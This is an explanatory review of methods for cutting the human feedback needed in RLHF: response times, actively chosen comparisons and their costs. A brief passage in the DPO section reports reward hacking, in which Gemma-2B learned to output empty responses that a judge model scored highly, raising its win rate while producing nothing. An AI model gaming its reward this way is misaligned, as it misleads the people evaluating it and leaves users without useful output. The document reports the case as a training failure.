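Answer times can also provide information. Psychologists have long known that people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices are almost all the same, but a customer who skips a product instantly probably dislikes it more than one who hesitates.

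They use the EZ diffusion model, a simple version of a standard psychological model of decision-making. It treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence. A point starts midway between two barriers, one for each option, and drifts towards the better option while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses when the point reaches a barrier. A strong preference produces a fast drift and a quick decision. The total response time also includes the time for reading the question and pressing the button, called non-decision time.

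Let v be the difference in reward between options A and B, and let a be the distance from the start to each barrier, which is larger for more cautious people. Counting a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the model gives

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

expected choice = tanh(av)

expected decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and the expected time is a² when v is zero. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward difference multiplied by 2a. Dividing the second by the third cancels the tanh:

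expected choice / expected decision time = v / a

So for a given person, this ratio is proportional to the strength of the preference.

The table applies the formulas to three preferences with a = 1. This value is realistic, since Li and colleagues estimated values between about 0.7 and 2.5. The last column follows from the statistical precision of each kind of estimate, assuming that there are many answers and the model is exactly right.

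| Strength of preference (v) | Chance of choosing A | Expected choice | Expected decision time | Ratio | Untimed answers needed to match one timed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (weak) | 60% | 0.197 | 0.99 s | 0.2 | 1.03 |
| 2 (strong) | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.48 s | 2 | 7 |
| 4 (very strong) | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.25 s | 4 | 186 |

Choices alone easily distinguish the weak preference from the others, and decision times add almost no information about it. But choices barely separate the strong preference (strength 2) from the very strong one (strength 4). If the same question were asked 20 times, a person with strength 2 would have a 70% chance of choosing A every time, and a person with strength 4 would have a 99% chance. Their average decision times would differ by a factor of almost two, and with 20 answers each, that difference would be about three times its standard error.

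Knowing how strong a preference is helps a reward model generalise. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that if someone strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, they must prefer B to C, even though nobody asked them to compare those two.

### Tests with simulated answers

Li and colleagues gave their learner a budget in seconds and asked it to find each person's favourite option. It asks questions until it has used part of the budget, drops the options that look worst, and repeats until one is left. They started from three existing datasets of real choices and response times:

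- 42 people choosing between gambles over food
- 31 people saying whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a fixed reference snack
- 39 people choosing between pairs of snacks

They fitted the EZ model to each person and used it to simulate new answers and response times. On all three datasets, the learner that used response times picked the wrong favourite less often than the same learner using only choices. It also did better overall than two older formulas for estimating preference strength.

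Another choice-only learner targeted weak preferences, where choices give the most information, and it did worse than both. Li and colleagues suggest this is because questions about weak preferences take longer to answer and the learner has to guess which preferences are weak. The second reason seems more important, because in the table's example, even per second of decision time, an untimed choice gives over six times as much information about the strength of a weak preference as about the strength of a strong one.

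The ratio needs several answers to the same question, but large datasets usually contain only one or a few. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, solve this by training the reward model to minimise the average of

(y − (T − t) × r₀ − t × r)²

Here y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the measured decision time, t is the predicted average time for that kind of question, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, and r is the improved estimate. When r₀ and r agree, the terms containing t cancel, so mistakes in the predicted time do little harm. For linear rewards, the error of choice-only training provably grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of the method that also uses decision times grows only polynomially.

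The experiments compared the method with ordinary training on choices and with a simpler loss that uses times without the correction. They covered linear rewards, small neural networks and Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. The method estimated rewards more accurately than both alternatives. The Pick-a-Pic test used prompts and images from the dataset, but the rewards came from an existing preference model, and the choices and times were simulated with the EZ model.

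Both papers present their gains as charts and don't give a number for how much human time their methods would save. More importantly, both generated their test answers with the EZ model, which their methods also assume. The results show that response times help if people behave like the EZ model, but a test on new human answers would be much stronger evidence.

### Tests with real response times

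Kaufmann and colleagues tried real response times from language-model comparisons. Their method assumes only that each annotator answers faster when the preference is stronger, so it ranks each annotator's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to match the ranking. With simulated times, it needed 61–83% as much data as ordinary training, a data efficiency of 1.2 to 1.6. Recording times takes almost no extra resources, so even an efficiency of 1.2 would easily pass the break-even rule.

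The real data came from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses. Response times in this dataset were not a useful signal of preference strength, even though the method also grouped comparisons by length. One likely reason is that the recorded times included rating the strength of the preference, picking categories and giving justifications. Agreement between annotators was a much better signal. Using it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3 percentage points, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes more human time per pair, because several people must compare the same responses (four in this dataset).

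Real response times did help in a simpler task. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) is about estimating the average preference of people who disagree. Suppose one person prefers A with strength 4 and two people prefer B with strength 1. The average favours A, but with a = 1 the three would choose B 59% of the time. Collecting more answers wouldn't change that, but response times can show that the first person's preference is stronger.

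They tested this on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Their estimate reached a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the average preference, compared with 0.993–0.994 for estimates from choices alone. Both are close to perfect, so the practical gain is small. The method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious. If some people simply decide faster, it will treat their preferences as stronger and give them too much weight.

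Some evidence also suggests that speed reflects confidence when people compare chatbot responses. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 annotators used the mouse to uncover blurred text as they read, and three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. Agreement was lower when reading times were longer, as the EZ model would suggest. However, agreement was higher when annotators re-read a response, although re-reading also takes time. A slow answer may therefore come from someone who can't decide or from someone who is being careful.

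### Reading, distraction and fatigue

In the snack and food experiments, non-decision time averaged between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds, and ignoring it made little difference to the results. Comparing long texts takes much longer. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, measured an average of 419 seconds (about seven minutes) per comparison of two long responses. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people rated pairs of 450-word stories on six dimensions, and the median time was 5.2 minutes. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), experts with a median of ten years' experience spent 242 hours on about 3,000 judgments, or nearly five minutes each. At the study's hourly rates, that is about $16 per judgment.

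Most of that time is probably spent reading, which can easily hide the signal. Suppose someone reads a long pair for 240 seconds and decides in 10, then reads a shorter pair for 180 seconds and decides in 20. Their preference on the long pair was stronger, but that pair took 50 seconds longer in total. Speed also varies widely between people. In the story study, the annotators' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, and one unusually fast annotator was a professional reader who kept a steady pace.

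Since reading takes so long, it may be more useful to ask annotators for more information once they have read the text. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators also mark the passages they liked or disliked and explain why, which took only 9% longer. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, turning each annotated pair into about ten training pairs. Human judges rated the resulting chatbot 169 Elo points above one trained on ordinary comparisons, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time. The test was small, though, and the uncertainty range for the gap was 4 to 247 points.

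Distraction adds more noise to the recorded times. CH-Wang and colleagues removed unusually long times to limit the effect of breaks, and *JudgmentBench* excluded 56 records of over 30 minutes from its time total. These filters can remove long breaks, but they miss short distractions such as a 20-second glance at a phone.

Fatigue may be worse because it can make people answer faster. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average length of a run of identical labels rose from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Agreement fell most steeply in the later batches, when two of the annotators were producing more long runs. Sentiment labelling is a different task from comparing model outputs, but similar behaviour would mislead response-time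 methods. If a tired annotator quickly clicked the same button every time, the EZ model would produce estimates of very strong preferences.

### When hard questions are worth the time

Favouring easy questions makes sense when the hard ones are hard because the two outputs are almost equally good, since people answer such questions unreliably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. If people have a usual choice and depart from it at random, an answer provides at most about 0.38 bits of information in the first case and 0.13 in the second. These figures are rough because so few people took part.

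Other questions are hard because the difference between the answers takes work to find. One medical answer might contain a dangerous dose that a reviewer would notice only after ten minutes of checking. Suppose that check provides 0.5 bits, and so does a 20-second question about tone. The question about tone then provides 30 times as many bits per second. If a mistake about the dose would do a hundred times as much harm as a mistake about tone, the check is still the better use of the reviewer's time, but a learner that ranks questions by information and time alone would skip it.

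Response times don't solve this problem. A reviewer may answer slowly because the outputs are nearly equal or because they are searching for a serious error, and the time alone can't distinguish the two. Response times also add the least information about weak preferences, which are likely to become more common as models improve, as happened with *Llama 2*.

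## Google DeepMind's test of chosen comparisons on a language model

The robots in the earlier studies learned rewards with a few weights, or at most a few thousand. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a language model with nine billion weights. The method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what ordinary training achieved with 200,000. However, a simulator answered the comparisons, so the study measures how many answers the method saves, not how much human time.

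### An earlier test with a fixed language model

Three of the same researchers had tried a simpler version two years before, in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). The experiments used Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and never changed its weights. Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the learner picked two of them to be compared. The results of the comparisons trained only a small reward network. In the tests, Nano wrote 100 new responses and the reward network picked the best, so performance could improve only if the reward network did.

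They compared four ways of picking the pair:

- Passive exploration took two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favoured responses with high predicted rewards and ignored uncertainty.
- Infomax used an ensemble of ten reward networks and asked about the pair on which their predictions varied most.
- Double Thompson sampling drew one of the ten networks at random and took its favourite response. It then kept drawing until it found a network with a different favourite, and asked for a comparison of the two.

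Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many questions to match the performance that random pairs reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept refining estimates of responses already known to be poor. The food-collecting robot would make the same mistake if it asked about a pear that neither of its routes passed.

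### One cycle of the 2026 method

The newer method also trains the language model, a version of Google's Gemma that had not yet had any RLHF. Each cycle has six steps:

1. The learner takes the next 64 prompts from a randomly ordered set of 200,000, which covers writing, coding, mathematics, summarising and other tasks.
2. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt. It picks each token (a word or part of a word) from its five most likely options, so the responses differ.
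3. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the outcome of all 120 possible pairs for each prompt, and the learner selects the pair on which the predictions vary most.
4. The simulator chooses one response from each selected pair.
5. The 64 choices update the reward model and the ensemble.
6. The reward model's scores update the language model, which then writes the responses for the next cycle.

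The measure of disagreement in step 3 is the variance. If network z gives response A a probability p_z of beating B, and p̄ is the average over the ensemble, then

variance = average of (p_z − p̄)²

This made-up example uses four networks instead of 100.

| Pair | Predicted chance that A wins | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in different words | 50%, 51%, 49%, 50% | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
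| Different answers | 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% | 0.125 | 0.405 |
| Good answer against nonsense | 97%, 98%, 96%, 97% | 0.00005 | 0.001 |

Like information gain, the variance is close to zero both when the choice is a coin toss and when everyone would choose the same way. But for small disagreements, the information gain in bits is roughly the variance divided by 1.39 × p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average prediction. The same variance corresponds to about five times as many bits when the average prediction is 95% as when it is 50%, so the variance rule favours evenly matched pairs more than information gain does.

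In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral", and a choice between those two would give some information about which answer is right.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Training 100 separate nine-billion-parameter reward models would take far too much computation. Instead, one large network, the backbone, converts each response into a list of numbers, and the 100 small networks each turn that list into a score. The small networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

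Each member of the ensemble adds the outputs of two networks, one with random weights that never change and one that learns from the answers. Where there are plenty of answers, the second network can correct for the first, so the members make similar predictions. Their predictions still differ where there are few answers, because their fixed networks differ. Without the fixed networks, 100 networks trained on the same answers might make similar predictions about unfamiliar responses only because they had learned in the same way.

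Before any answers arrive, the members disagree only because their weights are random. Every member gives similar scores to two responses that the backbone represents similarly, so the method starts by favouring pairs that the backbone represents differently. Later it stops choosing pairs to test differences whose value it has learned.

The ensemble is used only to choose questions. A separate network on the same backbone provides the scores that train the language model, and only training that network changes the backbone.

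The robot studies needed special methods to avoid ten nearly identical questions in a batch. In this test, each question in a batch comes from a different prompt, so Asghari and colleagues simply take the best pair for each prompt. Their method doesn't choose the prompts, and they leave that for future work.

### The nudge that prevents a collapse

To update the language model, the learner takes two responses and uses the reward model's probability p that the first would beat the second. The training signal for the first response is

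p − ½

The learner makes a response more likely if its signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. It uses every pair in both orders, so if p is 0.7, the better response gets a signal of +0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2.

Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate gave up some of the performance. They instead added a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge:

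p − ½ + ε

With an ε of 0.02, for example, the signals become +0.22 for the better response and −0.18 for the worse one. The difference between them is still 0.4, but the push up is now larger than the push down.

The paper shows that this works but doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that making a response less likely must make other text more likely, and the update doesn't control which text. If the upward and downward pushes are equal, probability could gradually shift towards text the model has never tried. A small surplus of upward pushes would keep probability on responses the model writes.

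In this test, the penalty keeps the language model close to a running average of its own recent weights, rather than to its starting point as is usual in RLHF. The model can therefore eventually move far from its starting point in small steps.

The learner uses 64 human answers to train the language model on 256 pairs of responses. For each question, it trains on the pair it asked about and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. It then takes 64 more prompts, has the model write 16 responses to each, and trains on two pairs per prompt without asking anyone. Asghari and colleagues also tried training directly on the choices, without a reward model. The extra pairs may explain why this beat offline training but not their online method.

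### Offline, periodic and online training

In offline training, developers collect all the comparisons once, using responses from a fixed model, and then train on them. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most existing RLHF as offline and argues that it wastes expensive feedback because it can't adapt what it explores. In online training, the model keeps changing as answers arrive, and the updated model writes the next responses. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms:

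| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | How it picks the pair | Rounds for 200,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | At random | 1 |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 choices | At random | About 8 |
| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 choices | Two of 16 at random | 3,125 |
| Information-directed | The current model, updated after every 64 choices | Highest variance among 16 | 3,125 |

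Periodic training starts again from the original model each time and uses all the answers so far. Retraining more often improves the results but takes more computation. Online training avoids this extra computation by adjusting the existing models.

The case for online training is that the language model soon moves away from its starting behaviour. An offline reward model is trained only on the starting model's responses, so it must extrapolate to score the better ones that appear during training.

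The experiment measures each trained model's win rate against the starting model. Both models answer 1,000 new prompts, and the win rate is the average probability that the simulator would choose the trained model's response. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate the offline method reached with 200,000, making it more than 10 times as data-efficient.

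### How much of the gain comes from choosing pairs?

That tenfold figure combines the effects of updating online and choosing pairs. Comparison with the online algorithm separates the two effects, because that algorithm updates just as often but picks two of the 16 responses at random. Its reward model has a simpler final layer, but the researchers found that the more complex layer didn't help the other algorithms.

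On the win-rate chart, every alternative does much better than offline training, and the information-directed method does best. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, describes periodic and online training as helping but still falling short of the information-directed method. So the change in training schedule and the choice of comparisons both contribute, but the paper gives a number only for their combined effect.

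Data efficiencies multiply. If, hypothetically, online updating alone had cut the number of choices needed from 200,000 to 50,000, its data efficiency would be 4. Choosing pairs would then have cut the number from 50,000 to 20,000, an efficiency of 2.5. A project that already updates its model online should use 2.5 in the break-even rule, because it would get the benefit of online updating anyway.

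*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) ran a similar test on a summarisation task, with the same training method throughout. Actively chosen comparisons again led to better performance than online training without active choice, which beat offline training. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration achieved gains of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts. Other experiments have found that random pairs do just as well as actively chosen ones.

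The 2026 comparison also doesn't settle which rule for choosing pairs is best, because it leaves out double Thompson sampling. Picking the pair with the highest variance is essentially infomax, which did worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Infomax may work better when the language model is also learning, because poor responses become rarer and the learner has fewer chances to waste questions on them.

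### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million chosen answers would match a billion offline ones. They fit this curve to the win rates of each method:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, a is the number at which the trained model would tie with the starting model, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline choices that would match n chosen ones:

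offline choices = a_off × (n/a_new)^(b_new/b_off)

The reported gains of about 10 at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million imply that b_new is about 2.2 times b_off. Offline training would therefore need about 150 times as many choices to match the improvement the new method gets from ten times as many. If we treat those two gains as exact, the formula gives the gains in between.

| Chosen answers | Equivalent offline answers | Gain |
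|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 6.6 million | 66 |
| 200,000 | 30 million | 150 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |

Only the first row is within the range of the experiment. The offline data end at 200,000 choices, one for each training prompt, so any gain much above 10 depends on extrapolating the offline curve. The last row extends that curve by a factor of 5,000 and the new method's curve by a factor of at least five.

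Small errors in the fit would greatly change the estimated gain at a million choices. The gain would be about 430 if the ratio of the two exponents were 10% lower, and about 2,300 if the ratio were 10% higher. If the exponents were equal, the gain would stay at 10.

A very large data efficiency can also correspond to a moderate difference in quality. Suppose both methods win 70% of the time at the point where they match, and b_off is 0.1. With a million answers each, the new method would win about 87% of the time and offline training about 74%. Offline training would need a billion answers to reach 87% because its win rate rises so slowly with more data. A developer who would never collect that many gains 13 percentage points in win rate rather than saving 999 million answers.

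The formula also assumes that both methods keep improving towards a 100% win rate. In the 2024 experiment, every method appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. A nine-billion-parameter model could reach its limit before a million choices, which would make the gain smaller than projected. If offline training levelled off first, the gain would be larger. The measured tenfold gain is much stronger evidence than the projection, and The Weekly Salt makes the same distinction.

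### 3,000 hours saved, 313 rounds added

If each comparison takes one minute and costs $0.50, needing 180,000 fewer saves 3,000 hours of work and $90,000. But collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, while offline training needs only one round of collection.

Running 313 rounds takes 52 hours at ten minutes a round, or six and a half working days of eight hours each. It takes more than ten months at one round a day, and would take six years on the weekly schedule that Meta used for *Llama 2*.

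A ten-minute round is realistic if annotators are available. At one minute per answer, eight people could each answer eight questions in eight minutes, leaving two minutes for the update. The table keeps the times per answer and per update fixed and varies the number of annotators.

| Annotators available | Time for 200,000 offline answers | Time for 20,000 chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 hours | 52 hours |
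| 64 | 52 hours | 16 hours |
| 1,000 | 3.3 hours | 16 hours |

With few annotators, the chosen questions save calendar time as well as work, because answering takes longer than updating. With more than about 210 annotators, offline collection finishes first, because everyone can work on the offline questions at once, while a batch of 64 chosen questions leaves the other annotators idle.

Waiting also reduces the saving. Eight annotators would be on duty for 417 hours in total, including 83 hours of waiting. With 64 annotators, each would wait two minutes for every minute of work, and the total would be about 1,000 hours, still far less than the 3,333 hours that offline collection requires.

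The one-day round is much harder to justify. If offline collection takes a week, choosing the questions adds about 44 weeks and saves $90,000. This is worthwhile only if each week of delay costs the project less than about $2,000.

Larger batches would reduce the number of rounds, to only 32 with 640 questions per batch. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain, because it tested updates only after every 64 choices and after every 25,600. Theoretical work on the number of rounds offers only partial guidance.

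### The computing cost

The paper doesn't report how much computation the selection took or how long the training ran, but its description of the algorithm allows a rough estimate.

The online algorithm already writes 16 responses per prompt, so choosing which to compare mainly requires running them through the reward model once more before asking the question. For 16 responses of 500 tokens each, a nine-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which would take less than a second on a data-centre chip that manages 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $3 an hour for the chip, that is less than a tenth of a cent per question. Training the ensemble adds to this, but the total should still be small next to the $0.50 cost of an answer. Under the break-even rule, spending one cent per question on selection is worthwhile if the data efficiency of choosing pairs is above 1.02.

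Online updating uses more computation per answer. The method generates 32 responses for each answer it receives, counting the extra prompts, while offline training generates four. But at those rates, 20,000 online answers require 640,000 responses, while 200,000 offline answers require 800,000. The new method may therefore need no more generation than the old one to reach the same win rate, though this count leaves out the computation used for scoring and training.

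The method's main burden is the 313 rounds that come with updating online. Within those rounds, choosing the pairs takes very little extra computation. In the early robot studies, by contrast, the computer took longer to work out each question than a person would need to answer it.

### A simulator in place of people

The simulator is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma, and trained on real human feedback. It scores both responses and picks one at random, with probabilities computed from the scores by the Bradley-Terry model. Asghari and colleagues used a larger model so that the simulated tastes would be too complicated for the learner to represent exactly, as human tastes may be.

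The simulated answers are noisy too. In the 2024 study, which used a similar simulator, asking the same question twice produced the same choice about 62% of the time. This would happen if the favoured response was chosen about three times in four, and an answer that noisy provides at most about 0.18 bits of information. Inconsistent answers alone are therefore unlikely to eliminate the benefit of choosing questions.

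However, the simulator follows the Bradley-Terry model, which the learner also assumes. Fatigue doesn't affect its judgments, and its preferences don't change between the first round and the last. The same simulator also judges the final models. If it has a bias, such as favoring confident answers, a method that learns its preferences faster will learn that bias faster too, and the resulting rise in win rate will look like an improvement. A test with new human judges would expose the problem.

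Real annotators might also need longer for the chosen pairs. In one of the paper's examples, the question is why the US government restricted private gold holdings in 1933. The low-variance pair is two one-sentence answers totalling about 60 words. The high-variance pair totals about 250 words, and its two answers reach the same conclusion through different explanations. Asghari and colleagues picked the example to illustrate the method, so it may not be typical. But if chosen pairs took twice as long to judge on average, a tenfold saving in judgments would be only a fivefold saving in human time.

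## When random selection does as well

In Google DeepMind's test, chosen comparisons beat random ones. Other experiments have found little or no advantage, and a few have found that choosing makes results worse. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reported one of the earliest such results in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that brought RLHF to deep learning. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of one- to two-second clips. They asked people to compare the pairs on which their reward predictors disagreed most, and in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

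### Mixed results since 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors on different random samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those with the highest variance among the three predictions. They called this rule "a crude approximation" and thought a learner should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information. They compared the rule with random questions using 700 simulated answers per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game.

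The learner did badly when it asked all its questions at the start instead of throughout training. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

Even a good selection rule would have saved little money. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 5,000 answers took about five hours and would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Halving the number of answers would have cut the total from $61 to $43.

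Later robot studies also had mixed results. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that choosing questions by disagreement helped with some simulated tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference to others. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers who want different things, got a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs. Random questions achieved most of the possible performance, and the amount of behaviour each question showed mattered much more than which clips it used.

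*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) used real human answers. Six people each answered 100 questions about movement through a maze, and the learner trained on only 15 of the answers. Random selection did slightly better when the 15 were picked from one person's answers, and selection by disagreement did slightly better when they were picked from all 600. The researchers think the selection method matters more when there are more questions to choose from. That is plausible, but the differences were small and only six people took part.

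### Direct preference optimization

Lee and colleagues ran a much larger test on language models in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026). They used an online version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Ordinary RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. For the policy that strikes this balance best, the reward of each response follows from how much more or less likely the response has become:

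reward = β × log(π / π_ref) + constant

Here π is the probability the policy now gives the response, π_ref is the probability the starting model gave it, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away. The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. If m is the implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss that DPO minimises:

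loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−m)))

For example, suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred response ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely. Then m is 0.46, which corresponds to a 61% chance that the judge picks the preferred response. More training on this pair would raise that figure.

### A rule that favours confident predictions

The selection rule has three steps:

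1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The rule keeps the prompts whose responses the policy considered least likely, on average. This is a rough estimate of the entropy of its responses.
3. From those prompts, the rule picks the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, in either direction.

Step 3 is surprising, because a large difference means that the policy already makes a confident prediction about which response will win. If the judge agrees, the answer changes little. The size of DPO's push on m is one minus the probability that the policy gave to the judge's choice, which leads to these figures:

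| Policy's prediction for its favourite | Push if the judge agrees | Push if the judge disagrees | Average push if the predictions are well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

So the rule helps mainly if the policy is often confidently wrong. DeepMind's rule instead selects pairs on which the members of an ensemble disagree.

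Step 2 might also increase the time people spend on each label. As written, the entropy formula doesn't divide by the length of the response, so it will tend to favour prompts with long answers, which take longer to read.

### Random selection wins 17 of 27

Oh and colleagues tested four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 10,000 examples for each of three goals. The harmlessness and helpfulness examples came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and the general instructions came from the UltraFeedback dataset.

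AI judges supplied all the labels. Three were reward models: DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (trained for safety). The others were three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers also used AI judges to measure win rates against the starting model. They tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the model.

The paper reports results for 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, with three runs of each method. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Here are five of the 27 combinations.

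| Goal | Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Instructions | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% |

Many of the 27 differences are small compared with the variation between runs. But random selection did better in all six combinations with GPT-5 judges, and clearly better in several. In the first row, the model trained on chosen pairs did no better than the starting model.

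Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained models need only modest steering and that their own responses already make informative pairs, leaving little for selection to add. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, and a poor selection rule could have produced the same results. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one rule, used small models and a narrow range of datasets, and depended on particular AI judges. They also say that much larger models could behave differently.

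### What a twentyfold slowdown costs

On an Nvidia H200 chip, one cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify even if active selection brought a small gain.

Whether active selection is worth the extra computing time depends on who provides the labels. If each cycle collects 64 labels (the training batch size), 10,000 labels take about 156 cycles. Those cycles take 7.9 hours of computing with active selection and 23 minutes with random selection. At $3 an hour for the chip, the extra time costs about $22. By the break-even rule, active selection would need a data efficiency of 1.22 to pay for itself with one-cent AI labels. With human labels at $0.50, it would need only 1.004, which means saving 45 of the 10,000 labels.

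The slowdown can cost far more when many annotators have to wait through it. Suppose each answer takes a minute. If one person answers all 64 questions in a batch, the wait lengthens the cycle from about 64 minutes to 67. If 64 people answer one question each, every answer uses 241 seconds of paid time instead of 69, so selection has to cut the number of answers by a factor of 3.5 to break even.

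### Collapses avoided and collapses caused

Active selection did have one apparent benefit, which was that it better preserved benchmark accuracy. This was clearest for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where average accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points under the Beaver judge and 12.4 under DeBERTa with random selection, but hardly changed with active selection.

Results varied widely between the runs behind these averages. The Beaver result has a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which would fit one run losing about 28 points while the other two barely changed. In one example of a collapse, Gemma-2B learned to give empty responses because Beaver scored them more highly. Its average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose above 70%.

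However, active selection didn't reliably prevent collapses. On the instruction dataset, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points under the Skywork judge with either method. Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under DeBERTa with active selection but gained 1.1 with random selection. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six with random selection and in three with active selection. With three runs each, this is only weak evidence that active selection makes training more stable.

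The benefit might also be smaller with human labels, since people are unlikely to keep preferring blank responses. Nobody has tested this.

### The same results with a sixth of the labels

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), published around the same time, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Its method matched or beat fixed ways of choosing pairs while using as little as one-sixth of the labels.

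The system collects responses to each prompt from 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of small networks on top of an existing reward model predicts the quality of each response and how uncertain that prediction is. A selection rule then picks two responses for an AI judge, Qwen3-235B, to label. After every 64 prompts, the ensemble trains on the new labels.

To compare the rules, Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model and, using DPO, a language model on each finished dataset. Both started from the same eight-billion-parameter model. They tested the language model on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat, and the reward model on RewardBench 2. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

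| Rule | Pair it favours | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that could be the best and one that could be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
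| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | A 32-billion-parameter model's response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

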